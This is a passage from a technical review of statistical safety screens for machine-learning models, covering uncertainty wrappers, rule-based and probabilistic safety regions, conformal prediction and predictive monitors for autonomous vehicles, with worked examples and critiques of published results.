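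The scope check estimates the probability that the model is being used somewhere it was not meant for. For a model that reads German traffic signs, the check could use the car's GPS position. Suppose the tree gives an uncertainty of 1% in the current weather, and the scope check gives a 2% probability that the car has left Germany. A cautious way to combine them is to count every prediction outside the scope as wrong, which gives a combined uncertainty of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%. If the car is certainly outside Germany, the combined uncertainty is 100% in any weather.

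### How many samples a leaf needs

The wrapper does not report the error rate counted in a leaf, which could be low by luck. It reports an upper bound at a chosen level of confidence. Suppose a leaf contains n independent calibration samples and the model got all of them right. If the true error rate is u, the probability of this happening is (1 − u)ⁿ. The bound at a confidence of 0.999 is the error rate at which this probability falls to 0.001:

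u = 1 − 0.001^(1/n).

For 200 samples, u is about 3.4%. The calculation for leaves with some errors is longer but follows the same idea.

| Calibration samples in the leaf | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound at confidence 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1% | 1.9% |
| 6,905 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |

A bound of 0.1% therefore requires about 6,900 samples without an error, which limits how finely the tree can divide the conditions. If the designers split the last leaf into 34 leaves of about 200 samples each, they would learn more about individual conditions, but each leaf's bound would rise to about 3.4%.

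The confidence level applies to one leaf at a time. A tree with eight levels of cuts can have up to 256 leaves. If each bound has a 0.1% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one of the 256 is too low is about 23%. Each bound also describes only the average over its leaf. If a leaf covers all distances under 15 metres, a pedestrian at 14.9 metres gets the same uncertainty as one at 2 metres, even if the model misses far more pedestrians at the longer distance.

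### Reading traffic signs in bad weather

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested a wrapper on a neural network that classifies German traffic signs. They used 1,307 series of about 30 photographs, each taken as a car approached a sign. The photographs came without weather data, so the team added nine kinds of artificial disturbance, including rain, haze, motion blur and a steamed-up lens. For calibration and testing, they chose realistic combinations based on weather records and street locations. Each leaf of the tree had at least 200 calibration samples, and the confidence level was 0.999.

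The network misread 7.89% of the test images. Because a car sees the same sign many times, the team also took a majority vote over the images of that sign so far. This reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average over the first ten images, and to 3.69% at the tenth.

The uncertainty of the vote is hard to estimate. If three images each have an uncertainty of 10%, multiplying these gives 0.1%, but this is only valid if the errors are independent, and a dirty lens that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. Groß and colleagues instead trained a second tree, which used the quality factors along with features of the series, such as the share of images that agreed with the vote. They compared the methods using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct prediction), so lower scores are better.

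| Uncertainty assigned to the majority vote | Brier score | Part due to understated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| That of the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product over all images | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Highest of any image | 0.0588 | below 0.00001 |
| Lowest of any image | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Second tree | 0.0356 | 0 |

The second tree assigned its lowest uncertainty, 0.72%, to 65.9% of cases. Suppose a screen accepts only these cases. Out of 1,000 votes, about 56 are wrong. The screen accepts 659 votes, of which at most about five should be wrong. It rejects the other 341, which contain about 51 errors and 290 correct predictions. The safety gain is therefore about 5.1%, the residual hazard at most about 0.5%, and the availability cost about 29%. This is a much larger reduction in errors than Gu and Easwaran achieved on the robot data, but the tasks differ, and the second tree also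 uses the network's own predictions, which makes it partly a check on the model's output.

The stated confidence of 99.9% is probably too high. The team made 28 versions of each of the 392 series in the calibration set, with different disturbances, and used ten images from each version. That gives 109,760 images, but they show only 392 approaches to a sign. If each approach counted as one independent sample, even a result with no errors would support a bound no lower than about 1.7%, more than twice the reported 0.72%. The different disturbances add some information, so the right figure depends on how strongly the errors on versions of the same series are correlated.

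### Classifying blood cells

The same problem had a visible effect in a medical study. Flow cytometry passes stained blood cells through a laser beam one at a time and records the light from each. Specialists then sort the cells into types by drawing boundaries on plots, a process called gating. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built four small neural networks to sort out lymphocytes and three kinds of lymphocyte (B cells, T cells and natural killer cells). The data came from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 measured events per donor. The team used 33 donors for training, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing. Error rates were low, from about 0.1% for T cells to 0.7% for natural killer cells.

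Weather is irrelevant here, so the team devised other quality factors. The simplest were the light intensities themselves. Another was the density of cells around each cell, which improved the estimates for lymphocytes and natural killer cells. For B cells and T cells, no factor beyond the intensities helped. Adding the percentile ranks of the intensities as factors made the estimates for natural killer cells worse.

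The wrapper's results also gave a range for the share of each cell type in a donor's blood. To get the lower limit for lymphocytes, the team added up the certainties (1 minus the uncertainty) of all the cells classified as lymphocytes. For the upper limit, they took the number of these cells and added the uncertainties of all the others. Most of the ranges contained the share found by manual gating, and they tended to be wider where the network was further off. Three of the test samples had different problems:

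- In sample 26, the network's sorting looked right and the manual gating was less accurate. The high uncertainty reflected errors in the labels.
- In sample 28, two groups of cells overlapped in the measurements. Manual gating would not have helped much, and the remedy was a new blood sample or different stains.
- In sample 18, the network was wrong, and the range was too narrow to include the share found by hand.

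Jöckel and colleagues suggest that the range for sample 18 may have been too narrow because cells from one donor are not independent. The calibration set contained 2.3 million events from only 33 donors. Even if none of those donors had a serious failure, one could conclude only that such failures affect fewer than about 13% of donors, at the study's confidence level of 0.99. They say it would be unrealistic to collect enough donors to fix this.

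Neither this study nor the traffic-sign study included a scope check, because all the data came from within the intended scope. Their results therefore apply only to the tree, not to the full method, which combines the tree with a scope check.

### Sudden jumps between leaves

A decision tree assigns every input to exactly one leaf, so a tiny change in one factor can change the uncertainty a lot. If a tree splits on distance at 15 metres, the uncertainty for a pedestrian may jump between 14.9 and 15.1 metres. The statistics remain valid, but the jump makes little physical sense, and noise in the distance measurement can make the uncertainty switch back and forth.

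Gerber and colleagues tried several ways to smooth the jumps. A random forest averages many trees with cuts in different places. Fuzzy and soft trees send an input down more than one branch and weight the results, so an input halfway between a leaf with an uncertainty of 2% and one with 10% would get 6%. Gerber and colleagues tested these methods on a pedestrian detector in CARLA, a driving simulator, with about 400,000 data points each for calibration and evaluation.

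All the alternatives gave smoother estimates than the single tree. The random forest had a slightly better Brier score (0.119 against 0.122), while the fuzzy tree (0.136) and the soft tree (0.162) did worse. The alternatives are also harder to read. An engineer can explain a single tree's estimate by following one path, but a fuzzy tree with eight levels may spread an input over as many as 256 leaves.

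Gerber and colleagues also found that all the smoother methods understated uncertainty far more than the single tree did. This may partly result from their measure, which compares the stated uncertainty with the error rate among inputs that received the same value. A single tree produces only a few values, so each group is large. A smooth method can give almost every input its own value, and in a group of one the error rate is either 0% or 100%, so every error looks like a badly understated risk. The soft tree's results suggest this happened, because the same calculation rated its separation of right from wrong predictions as almost perfect, yet its overall score was nearly the worst.

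The smoother methods lose the bound. The 6% in the example blends two bounds, and nobody has counted errors in a group of inputs to which it applies. Smoothing also does not stop a screen from flickering, because any threshold creates a new border between accepted and rejected inputs. Gerber and colleagues make no general recommendation, but for a safety function the single tree seems the better choice, since its bounds have a clear meaning and an engineer can check the cuts.

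### Safety regions with no observed errors

A wrapper gives every region an error rate. Narteni, Orani and colleagues (2022) at Italy's National Research Council instead look for regions with no dangerous errors, which they call "safety regions" in *Sensitivity of Logic Learning Machine for reliability in safety-critical systems*. Their main test case is a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate by radio. The model predicts whether the vehicles will collide when the leader brakes. The dangerous error is to predict "safe" before a collision, so the region should contain only safe cases.

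The model is a Logic Learning Machine, a classifier made of if-then rules. It converts each feature into a binary string, searches for patterns that identify one class, and translates them back into conditions such as "speed at most 54.5 km/h and at most five vehicles". Its rules can overlap, unlike the leaves of a decision tree.

To find out which conditions matter most, the researchers remove one condition from a rule and measure how much the rule's error rises. They multiply this increase by the share of the class that the full rule covers. A condition thus ranks highly if it prevents many errors in a widely applicable rule. They then use the top-ranked conditions to build a region in one of three ways:

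- The "outside" method starts with the feature ranges most typical of collisions and expands them until they include every collision in the data. Everything that remains is the safety region.
- The "inside" method starts with the ranges most typical of safe cases and shrinks them until no collision is left inside.
- The third method trains the model so that no single rule makes an error on the training data, joins the four rules that cover the most safe cases, and tightens their thresholds to remove errors that appear in other data.

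The platooning data came from a simulator. *From Explainable to Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (Narteni, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports 4,744 simulated cases, with 30% set aside for testing. Each case has five features: the number of vehicles, the leader's braking force, the share of radio messages lost, the initial distance between vehicles and the initial speed. A case counts as a collision if two vehicles came within 2 metres of each other.

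The researchers report the share of safe cases that each region covers. Coverage of all inputs is slightly different, because some inputs are collisions. That coverage can be estimated, because the ordinary model's accuracy and per-class error rates imply that about 8% of the test cases were collisions.

| Method | Safe cases accepted | Collisions accepted | Coverage of all inputs (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
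| Outside, two features | 34% | 0% | 31% |
| Outside, three features | 19% | 0% | 17% |
| Inside, two features | 13% | 0% | 12% |
| Joined rules, before tightening | 55% | 5% | 51% |
| Joined rules, after tightening | 45% | 2% | 42% |

The best region without a collision accepts a case if fewer than 41.5% of messages are lost and the leader brakes with a force of less than 4,370 newtons. Any engineer can understand this rule. The choice of features matters, though, because the other vehicles cannot know in advance how hard the leader will brake. In practice, the second condition would have to be enforced by limiting the leader's braking, which could be dangerous in an emergency.

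The region excludes about two-thirds of the safe cases, and adding a third feature made it even smaller. As with a range check on each feature, a single value outside the limits causes rejection. Joined rules can follow a more complicated boundary and therefore accept more cases, but some collisions remained even after tightening.

### Why zero observed errors is not a zero error rate

The regions have what the researchers call "statistical zero error" because the algorithm moves the thresholds until no collision in the data is left inside. It would find such a region even if a few collisions were scattered at random, and the next collision could then fall inside it. Each rule was free of errors on the training data, but the joined rules accepted 5% of the collisions in other data. The researchers then used the test set to tighten the thresholds, so they had no untouched data left to measure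 the result.

Even a test on fresh data could not have shown that the collision rate was zero. If the researchers had fixed the best region first and then applied it to the test set of about 1,420 cases, it would have accepted about 445 safe cases and no collisions. The formula used for the wrapper's leaves would then put the collision rate below about 1.5%, at a confidence of 0.999. The joined rules would have accepted about 590 safe cases and two collisions, a rate of about 0.3%. With so few cases, the difference between none and two could easily be due to chance.

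The second dataset shows that a result of zero missed cases can depend on very little data. Fifteen people performed a simulated industrial task for three hours while wearing motion sensors, and the model predicted whether they were tired. The 2022 paper reports that the joined rules covered 42% of the cases without fatigue and missed no case of fatigue. The 2021 paper reports the same rules, adjustments and 42% coverage, but reports that the rules missed 2% of the cases of fatigue.

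Because the rules are readable, outsiders can find mistakes in them that nobody could find by reading a neural network's weights. Narteni's doctoral thesis, *Reliability Assessment Methods for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), repeats the platooning test with Skope-Rules, another program that learns rules. It reports that tightening the rules reduced the accepted collisions from 4% to 2% and the accepted safe cases from 57% to 52%. But the adjusted rules are looser than the originals. One speed limit rises from 45.5 to 75 km/h, and one limit on lost messages rises from 32% to 37%. Looser limits can only add cases to a region, which cannot reduce either percentage, so either the limits or the percentages must be wrong.

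Narteni describes the three methods as heuristic, with no formal theoretical basis. The search also takes a lot of computation with more than two or three features, because it tries many combinations of thresholds. Narteni therefore turns to conformal prediction, which can give a proven bound on the error rate.

### Monitors that predict when to hand over control

Hazem Torfah and colleagues developed a framework for learning monitors that predict whether the whole system is about to become unsafe, whereas a wrapper estimates whether the current prediction is wrong. For a moving vehicle, predicting unsafe states may be more useful, because many prediction errors are harmless and it may be too late to brake by the time a dangerous one appears. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, explains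 the framework and tests a variation of it.

The framework defines the operational design domain more exactly than a written list of conditions does. It starts with a safety requirement, such as "do not collide", a set of quantities that the vehicle can observe, and a prediction horizon of d time steps. A sequence of observations belongs to the domain if every possible situation that matches it will remain safe for the next d steps. Because sensors do not reveal everything, two different situations can produce identical readings. If either could lead to a collision within d steps, the readings lie outside the domain.

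Nobody can list all these sequences for a complex system, so the monitor has to learn an approximation. Engineers simulate many drives, record the observations, and label each sequence by whether a violation followed. They train a classifier, such as a decision tree, to predict this label from a fixed number of recent observations. They then run the simulator with this monitor in place, add its missed violations and false alarms to the training data, and train the next version, repeating the cycle. When the finished monitor raises an alarm, a safe controller takes over.

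The monitor may use only what the vehicle can measure on the road. A simulator provides the exact position of every car, but a monitor trained on those positions would be useless outside the simulator.

The horizon has to be long enough for the fallback to work. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about two seconds and 14 metres to stop. If the monitor receives ten observations per second, it must predict at least 20 steps ahead. A longer horizon gives more time but makes prediction harder, because more can happen in between. Cluitmans therefore separately counts late alarms, where the monitor correctly predicted a collision but the car could not stop in time.

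Cluitmans tested decision-tree monitors in three simulated scenarios of increasing complexity. In each, a moving car had to avoid a parked one, with no other cars present, and it braked when the monitor raised an alarm. In simple scenarios, the monitors kept the share of runs with a collision very low and the alarm rate stable. In more complex ones, they overfitted the training runs and raised far more alarms than there were collisions. Cluitmans concludes that complex scenarios need other kinds of classifier. Switching would lose some of the readability that makes decision trees attractive. All these scenarios were also much simpler than ordinary traffic.

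The alarm rate is also hard to interpret because it includes both justified and false alarms. Once the car has braked, engineers cannot tell from that run whether it would have crashed. In a simulator, they could rerun the same drive with the monitor switched off and count the false alarms. They cannot do this on the road, where a monitor that stops the car too often may look the same as one that prevents many accidents.

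## Accepted regions with a statistical guarantee

The rule-based regions for vehicle platoons contained no collisions in the data used to build them, but it was unknown how many later collisions would fall inside. In *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023) allow a fixed number of unsafe examples inside the region, which lets them prove a limit on how often unsafe inputs will be accepted.

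### One parameter that moves the boundary

The method starts with a classifier that has learned to separate safe inputs from unsafe ones. In the platooning task, an input is safe if the vehicles do not collide. For a screen in front of another model, "safe" can mean that that model's prediction is right. The proof holds in both cases because it doesn't depend on what the labels mean.

Suppose the classifier computes a number h(x) for each input x and calls the input safe if h(x) is negative. Carlevaro and colleagues add a scaling parameter ρ, so the safe region is all inputs with h(x) + ρ < 0. Raising ρ shrinks the region. They call a classifier with such a parameter scalable. Any ordinary classifier becomes scalable this way, and so would a density score or the score from a partitioning tree.

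Each input x lies exactly on the region's boundary for one value of ρ, here −h(x). The screen uses this value as the input's score and accepts the input if the score exceeds ρ. To choose ρ, the designers compute the score of every unsafe point in the calibration set and take the r-th largest. For example, if r is 3 and the unsafe points have scores of 2.4, 1.9, 1.1, 0.3 and −0.6, then ρ is 1.1, and the points with scores of 2.4 and 1.9 remain inside the region.

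The theorem assumes n calibration points, safe and unsafe together, drawn independently from the inputs expected in service. If r is small enough that

Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summed from i = 0 to r − 1,

then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Pr(input is unsafe and accepted) ≤ ε.

The risk level ε limits the share of future inputs that are both unsafe and accepted. δ limits the chance that an unrepresentative calibration set produces a region that exceeds ε. Suppose ε is 0.01, δ is one in a million, and a million teams each collect their own calibration set. On average, at most one team will get a region where more than 1% of future inputs are both unsafe and accepted.

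The sum in the condition is the probability of finding fewer than r unsafe, accepted inputs among n if their true share were exactly ε. When that probability is tiny, a region for which the true share exceeded ε would almost certainly have contained at least r unsafe calibration points.

### How many calibration points are needed

Carlevaro and colleagues give a convenient formula that satisfies the condition:

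n ≥ (7.47/ε) × ln(1/δ), with r = εn/2, rounded up.

For ε = 0.01 and δ = one in a million, ln(1/δ) is 13.8, so n is about 10,320 and r is 52. The region then contains 51 unsafe calibration points, about half the 103 expected if the true unsafe share were 1%. The designers leave this margin so that δ can be this small.

Reducing ε increases the required number of points much more than reducing δ does. Relaxing δ to one in a thousand only halves the number of points, while an ε of 0.00001 would require more than ten million. The formula is somewhat conservative, since the exact sum allows r = 59 for 10,320 points.

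Designers with less data can choose a smaller r. With r = 1, the region excludes every unsafe calibration point, and 1,375 points are enough for the same ε and δ. This is the same calculation as for an uncertainty wrapper's leaf with no errors. But a single unsafe point that looks very safe can then shrink the region to almost nothing. With 10,320 points, designers can ignore the 51 unsafe points that look safest.

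Independent data is hard to get from a moving machine. Neighbouring readings in the wall-following robot's recording are nearly identical, and the whole recording contains 5,456 readings, about half of what the formula requires for ε = 0.01.

Designers can also compare several classifiers on the same calibration set. With m candidates, the chance that the guarantee fails for at least one of them is at most mδ. If δ is one in a million, they can calibrate nine versions and keep the one that accepts the largest number of safe points, with a failure chance of at most nine in a million.

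### What the theorem limits

The theorem limits the residual hazard, the share of all inputs that are both unsafe and accepted. It does not limit selective risk, the error rate among accepted inputs. If 500 of 10,000 inputs are unsafe and a region accepts 2,500 inputs, including 100 unsafe ones, the residual hazard is 1% and the selective risk is 4%.

| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and accepted, as a share of all inputs | 100/10,000 | 1% |
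| Unsafe, as a share of accepted inputs | 100/2,500 | 4% |
| Accepted, as a share of unsafe inputs | 100/500 | 20% |

This region meets a limit of 1%, but it is a poor screen because it rejects three-quarters of all inputs and lowers the error rate only from 5% to 4%. Accepting 20% of inputs at random would also meet the limit, without lowering the error rate. The guarantee is therefore no evidence that the classifier can separate safe inputs from unsafe ones.

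Rare hazards cause a related problem. If only 0.4% of inputs are unsafe, a calibration set of 10,320 points will contain about 41 unsafe ones. That is fewer than the 52 needed to set the threshold, so the procedure accepts every input. The 1% limit still holds, but only because fewer than 1% of inputs are unsafe to begin with. A useful ε has to be well below the share of unsafe inputs, which may require a very large calibration set in a well-designed system.

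Dividing ε by coverage gives a limit on selective risk. At 25% coverage, an ε of 1% limits selective risk to 4%. To lower the limit to 1%, the designers would need an ε of 0.25% and about 41,280 calibration points. The stricter setting would also reduce coverage.

The two rates are easy to confuse. The 2023 paper's formula is correct, but a sentence below it describes the result as a probability "conditioned" on acceptance.

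### The platooning test

Carlevaro and colleagues tried the method on 20,000 simulated platoons. They trained three kinds of classifier on 3,000 runs: a support vector machine, logistic regression, and support vector data description, which encloses the safe cases in the smallest possible sphere. They calibrated nine versions of each at three risk levels, using 10,320, 2,064 and 1,032 calibration runs respectively. These sizes correspond to a δ of one in a million, and r is 52 for all three.

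The table shows how many safe calibration runs the best version kept, and the range of collision rates measured on test data across all nine versions.

| Risk level ε | Classifier | Safe runs kept | As a share of all calibration runs | Measured collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Support vector machine | 2,361 | 23% | 0.01–0.04 |
| | Data description | 3,548 | 34% | 0.01–0.02 |
| | Logistic regression | 5,378 | 52% | 0.02 |
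| 0.05 | Support vector machine | 844 | 41% | 0.04–0.08 |
| | Data description | 889 | 43% | 0.05–0.06 |
| | Logistic regression | 953 | 46% | 0.00–0.03 |
| 0.10 | Support vector machine | 495 | 48% | 0.09–0.16 |
| | Data description | 529 | 51% | 0.09–0.11 |
| | Logistic regression | 597 | 58% | 0.06–0.10 |

The measured rate is above ε in 28 of the 81 combinations, including 15 of the 27 at the strictest level. If the theorem's assumptions held, the probability that at least one true rate at a given level was above ε would be at most 27 in a million. Random variation in the test data is not a good explanation either. If all the remaining 6,680 runs were used for testing at the strictest level, a rate that rounds to 0.02 would be at least four standard errors above 0.01.

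Carlevaro and colleagues do not explain the excess, but they may have reported selective risk, the collision rate among accepted runs, which the theorem doesn't limit. At ε = 0.10, the region contains 51 of the 1,032 calibration runs that ended in a collision, so the measured rates should be near 5%. Most are between 9% and 12%, which is close to the selective risk. For the data description that kept 529 safe runs, for example, the selective risk is 51/(529 + 51), or 8.8%, and the paper reports 0.09. Reporting selective risk would also explain why the smallest regions tend to have the highest rates.

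The calculation matches the reported results less closely at the lower risk levels, and it does not match them for logistic regression at ε = 0.01, where it gives 0.9% and the paper reports 2%. Logistic regression also accepted 52% of the runs at ε = 0.01 but at most 46% at 0.05, although a stricter threshold on the same classifier cannot accept more runs. An error in the experiment is also possible. The test does not confirm that the method works in practice, although the proof does not depend on the test.

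### The same method for images

A neural network with two classes usually outputs a probability that the input is unsafe, and the boundary value is then 0.5 minus that probability. *A probabilistic scaling approach to conformal predictions in binary image classification* (Carlevaro, Narteni and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to such networks without retraining them. One task was to classify 5,856 chest X-rays as normal or showing pneumonia. With "normal" as the safe label and ε = 0.01, the aim was to make missed cases of pneumonia rare.

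According to the paper, the result means that at most 1% of pneumonia images are labelled normal. But the theorem only limits missed cases to 1% of all images, so the share of pneumonia cases missed could be higher. The dataset is also too small for a δ of one in a million at this risk level. Under the formula, even calibrating on every image would only support a δ of about one in 2,500.

For a neural network, this region amounts to a threshold on the model's own confidence, so, like that confidence score, it is less reliable on inputs far from the training data.

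### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is an older method that also sets a threshold from the ranks of calibration scores. It replaces the single predicted label with a set of labels and guarantees how often that set will contain the true one. It assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution. The usual version has three steps:

1. Choose a score that measures how badly a label fits an input, such as 1 minus the model's probability for that label. Compute it for the true label of each of the n calibration points.
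2. Take the k-th smallest of these scores as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
3. For a new input, put every label whose score is no higher than the threshold into the prediction set.

With 99 calibration points and ε = 0.1, k is 90. The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks, which *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) sets out. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration points, its true label's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score is k/(n + 1), or 90%, so the set contains the true label 90% of the time. The literature calls this probability "coverage", but "set coverage" is clearer here because coverage already means the share of inputs accepted.

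The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration points and the new one would not change their joint distribution. This is slightly weaker than independence. The guarantee can fail if the inputs change after calibration or if someone manipulates them. *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model* (Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem.

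Designers also keep calibration data out of training to preserve exchangeability. A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so the calibration scores would be too low if the model had trained on that data. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) explains that training on separate data ensures that the same fixed model scores both the calibration points and the new input.

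The basic guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over inputs. With 99 points and ε = 0.1, about 46% of calibration sets produce a threshold that misses the true label more than 10% of the time. A team certifying one machine with one calibration set needs a stronger guarantee, which δ provides in a probabilistic safety region. In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) study these stronger conformal guarantees alongside the classical problem of estimating a probability from independent yes-or-no trials. They note that many safety certification tasks take that form.

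### Conformal safety regions

With two labels, a prediction set can contain only "safe", only "unsafe", both or neither. *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2024) defines the conformal safety region as all inputs whose prediction set contains only "safe". A screen can accept these inputs and reject the rest.

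Suppose the score is 1 minus the model's probability for a label, and the threshold is 0.7. If the model assigns "safe" a probability of 90%, "safe" scores 0.1 and "unsafe" scores 0.9. The set contains only "safe", so the screen accepts the input. If the probability is 60%, the scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so the set contains both labels and the screen rejects the input.

The guarantee holds because, if an accepted input is unsafe, its set lacks the true label, which happens for at most a share ε of all inputs. This again limits residual hazard, not selective risk. The limit can also be stricter than necessary, because ε includes safe inputs whose sets lack the label "safe", although rejecting them endangers nobody.

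Toscano-Duran, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues compared the two kinds of region in *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions* (2025), using 10,000 simulations of 20 small robots crossing one another's paths. A support vector machine used four statistics of "persistent entropy", a measure of how evenly the robots are spread out, to predict whether a run was free of collisions. The last two columns of the table are estimated from the published accuracies and error rates, which imply that about 40% of runs had a collision.

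| Region, with ε = 0.1 | Collision runs accepted | Safe runs rejected | Collisions accepted, share of all runs | Collisions, share of accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 25% | 8% | 10% | 15% |
| Probabilistic safety region | 12% | 26% | 5% | 10% |
| Conformal safety region | 17% | 16% | 7% | 12% |

Toscano-Duran and colleagues present ε as a limit on the collision rate among accepted runs. The conformal region exceeds that limit, with a rate of 12% against 10%. Both regions are well within the limit that the theorems actually establish. The probabilistic region's rate of 5% is expected, since the formula sets r at half of εn.

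The robots could not use this screen while moving, because the four statistics describe a complete run. The researchers also approximated the regions with readable rules, but these gave less protection. The rules for the conformal region accepted 26% of the runs with collisions, compared with 17% for the region itself.

Narteni's thesis starts with a classifier that already consists of readable if-then rules. It applies conformal prediction using a score called CONFIDERAI, which depends on how far an input lies from the edges of the rules that cover it, how much those rules overlap, and how well each rule performs. The thesis then labels each input by whether its prediction set contains only the target label, and trains a second set of rules on these new labels. The conformal limit applies to the prediction sets, so the new rules still need their own test on fresh data.

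### An average guarantee can fail locally

Suppose a vehicle drives by day 90% of the time. None of the daytime inputs are both unsafe and accepted by the screen, but 10% of the nighttime inputs are. The residual hazard over all inputs is then 1%, so the screen meets an ε of 0.01, even though the hazard is 10% for someone who drives only at night.

The 2024 paper on conformal safety regions tested three classifiers on a computer security task, detecting tunnels, which are hidden connections that an intruder disguises as ordinary requests for internet addresses. The data had 10,000 examples with 12 features describing the sizes of requests and answers and the time between them. For all three classifiers, the average share of prediction sets without the true label was at most ε. But the support vector machine always had a lower error rate for tunnels than for normal traffic. Data description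 had a higher error rate for tunnels, and the gap widened as ε increased. Only logistic regression had nearly the expected error rate for both.

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for every input. Fuchs, Bary and Macq, in *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*, describe a full guarantee of this kind as well known to be unattainable. This is because continuous measurements almost never repeat exactly, so a finite calibration set gives no certain information about any one point. A small pocket of unsafe inputs could lie between the calibration points without affecting any of them. A method whose guarantee holds at every input, for every possible distribution, has to allow for such a pocket everywhere. It would have to include "unsafe" in nearly every prediction set, and the screen would accept almost nothing.

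Designers can, however, obtain guarantees for groups they define in advance, such as day and night. They calibrate a separate threshold for each group, and the same theorem applies within it. At an ε of 0.01 and a δ of one in a million, each group needs its own 10,320 calibration points, so 20 combinations of weather and lighting would need more than 200,000. The guarantee still holds only on average within each group, as with the leaves of an uncertainty wrapper. Local methods avoid fixed groups by adapting the prediction set to how similar the new input is to each calibration example. Fuchs and colleagues present these methods as approximations to the full guarantee.

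The groups can also be the true labels. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a method that can be calibrated on unsafe robot states alone. The method treats a new state as unsafe unless its p-value is low, which means that the state looks different from the unsafe examples. If a screen accepts only states with a p-value below 0.01, it will accept at most 1% of unsafe states on average.

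This limit applies no matter how common unsafe states are, so it is still meaningful when they are rare. It requires at least 100 unsafe examples, because with n examples the p-value cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1). A screen could still meet the limit while rejecting almost every safe state. In the robot study, using safe examples as well as unsafe ones gave lower p-values in the safe region, so a screen could accept more of that region.

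### Guarantees that need stronger assumptions

A guarantee for every input is possible if the designers know the form of the distribution. *Exact characterization of ε-Safe Decision Regions for exponential family distributions* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2025) defines a region that includes an input only if that input's probability of being unsafe is at most ε. Selective risk in the region is an average of these probabilities, so it cannot exceed ε.

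They derive the region exactly for exponential families, a broad class that includes the normal and gamma distributions. Let p be the overall share of safe inputs. By Bayes' rule, an input x belongs to the region if

ln[f(x | unsafe)/f(x | safe)] ≤ ln[p/(1 − p)] + ln[ε/(1 − ε)],

where f is the probability density of x within each class. The left side determines the shape of the boundary, and the right side determines only where along that shape the limit falls.

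Suppose a single feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 for safe inputs and 4 for unsafe ones. The left side is then 4x − 8. With p = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the region includes every x up to 0.85. If 95% of inputs are safe, it extends to 1.59. Designers can therefore move the threshold without retraining the classifier when only the share of unsafe inputs changes.

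Real data rarely follow a known formula, so Carlevaro and colleagues also train a support vector machine to approximate the region. It learns one boundary shape that suits many shares of safe inputs, and they then use a calibration set to set the threshold. On simulated normal data, with a target of at most 5% of unsafe points accepted, three versions accepted between 0% and 0.9%. The learned region meets the limit on selective risk only approximately, and the test used the kind of data that the theory assumes.

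Another approach replaces labelled outcomes with a formal property of the network. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* searches for all parts of a given input domain where such a property holds. For the wall-following robot, the property might be that the network never commands a left turn when the left sensors show an obstacle within 30 centimetres. Finding every such part exactly is computationally intractable in general, so the paper's method, ε-ProVe, uses sampling to find an underestimate of the safe area, with a probabilistic guarantee. A screen built this way could enforce only properties that engineers can write down. Many perception tasks have no such property. Recognising pedestrians is one example, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

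## Choosing the threshold: error rate against the share of inputs accepted

How strict a screen's threshold should be depends on how much harm errors and rejections cause. Chow worked out the best trade-off between the two in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for the ideal case in which the designers know every prediction's probability of being wrong.

### From two costs to a threshold

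Suppose a correct prediction costs nothing, an error costs Cₑ and a rejection costs Cᵣ. If a prediction has a probability r of being wrong, accepting it costs r × Cₑ on average, while rejecting it costs Cᵣ. Accepting is therefore cheaper if

r < Cᵣ/Cₑ.

Suppose a wrong command is 100 times as bad as stopping the robot. Under Chow's rule, the screen should then accept predictions with an error probability below 1%. The decision depends only on which side of this cutoff the probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this fact to build classifiers that reject inputs without estimating the probabilities.

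The rest of this section uses one invented example. A model gets 200 of 10,000 labelled inputs wrong, and the designers are considering three thresholds. Each rejection counts as a loss of 1 unit.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors accepted | Total cost if an error costs 100 | Total cost if an error costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 200 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Loose | 9,500 | 95 | 10,000 | 95,500 |
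| Medium | 8,000 | 16 | 3,600 | 18,000 |
| Strict | 5,000 | 1 | 5,100 | 6,000 |

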